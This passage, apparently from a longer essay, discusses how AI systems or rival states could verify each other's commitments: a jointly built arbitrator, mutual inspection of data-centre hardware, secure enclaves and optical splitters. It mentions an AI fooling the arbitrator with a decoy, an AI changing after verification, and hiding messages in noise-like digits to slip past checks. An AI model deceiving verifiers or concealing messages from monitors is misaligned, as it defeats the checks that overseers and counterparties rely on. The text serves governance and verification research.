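AIs that don't want to give up their resources could jointly build a machine to judge whether their promises are sincere. Leskelä describes an arbitrator that has far more computing power than any AI it examines and probably no goals of its own. If several AIs of similar ability build it together, they can be fairly confident that none of them has secretly biased it. The arbitrator doesn't punish anyone, so AIs that disagree about what the rules should be might still accept it. Its builders could add a few rules to stop anyone from using it to make threats more credible.

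The arbitrator could also protect secrets. An AI could show the arbitrator code that it wouldn't show a rival, and the rival would learn only the verdict.

It is unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be than the AIs it examines, since people still can't explain most of what a worm with 302 neurons does. Leskelä therefore expects the arbitrator to rely partly on an AI's origins and history, and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

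The arbitrator would also be expensive, and it would have to grow as the AIs using it grew. With the standard payoffs, a verified bargain raises each side's payoff from 1 to 2, a total gain of 2, so an arbitrator that costs 1,000 units has to make more than 500 bargains possible to be worth building. However, Leskelä suggests that AIs might make their most valuable commitments early and have less use for it afterward.

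An arbitrator is at a disadvantage to a merged machine because it has to examine AIs that already exist. Stiennon's AI could fool it with the same decoy, unless the AI's history and behaviour revealed the deception. An honest AI could also change after the verdict. Joint construction makes the arbitrator trustworthy, but the AIs it examines would still have to establish the identity, persistence and exclusivity claims.

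### States that check each other's AI

Harack and colleagues study a similar problem among governments. They assume that future treaties may have to cover even secret military uses of AI, so a state must be able to show that it follows the rules without revealing what it computes.

In one proposal, rival states verify the hardware in a data centre together, from the ground up. Inspectors check that the building matches its design and contains only the declared equipment. They do most of this work at the start, then return for random checks, when the owner replaces something, and when the other side challenges a claim. Between visits, cameras and other sensors monitor the site for tampering. Once both sides trust the hardware, they can use attestation to check the software.

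The owner then runs its computations inside a boundary that no data can cross unnoticed. The hardware keeps a full record for the owner and sends the other state only hashes of it. Both states have verified a second data centre on neutral territory. When the owner wants to show that it followed the rules, it sends the encrypted record there. The neutral machines check the record against the hashes and run the other state's tests on it. Both states learn the result without seeing each other's secrets.

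Engineers from both sides could also design this equipment together, as American and Soviet teams did with methods for verifying nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. This would also help two AIs, if they had time to wait for outsiders to respond.

Harack and colleagues judge the following agreements by how well states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort.

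| Agreement | Verifiable now | Verifiable after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating weapons that use AI | Very limited | Limited |

Pooling resources is the closest of these to a merger. States can already verify it, because a shared institution usually gives its members enough information to see how it uses their contributions. But a state pools only some of its resources, and the other states don't have to verify what it does with the rest.

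Harack and colleagues think that existing technology could support mutual verification of hardware and code, but that engineers would have to rebuild much of the equipment for this purpose. They know of no existing system that lets a state prove exactly what it computed while keeping those computations secret. They report that nobody believes any civilian AI data centre could withstand a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, and that reaching that standard would take years of intense work.

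MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a small pilot with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model ran inside a secure enclave, an isolated part of a computer, and only after Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute had both approved the code. This added less than 5% to the computing cost. But the engineers couldn't replace all of Google's proprietary code with open code, so the institute accepted that it couldn't inspect some of it. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation, the record of what code was running. Two cooperative organisations might reasonably accept this arrangement, but an AI that suspected Google of cheating would learn little from it.

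The two sides could also avoid sharing any computer. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a method, attributed to Cankaya, that uses an optical splitter. This device has no electronics and sends copies of a light signal along two paths. Each side receives the same data and processes it on its own machines, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. The building's outgoing data also passes through a splitter, so the verifier can compare that data with its own results.

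The verifier would still have to make sure that no data enters or leaves by another route. Harack and colleagues warn that this is becoming harder as transmitters and the drones that could carry them into a building shrink. The owner could also hide a message in data that passes through the checks, for example in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise.
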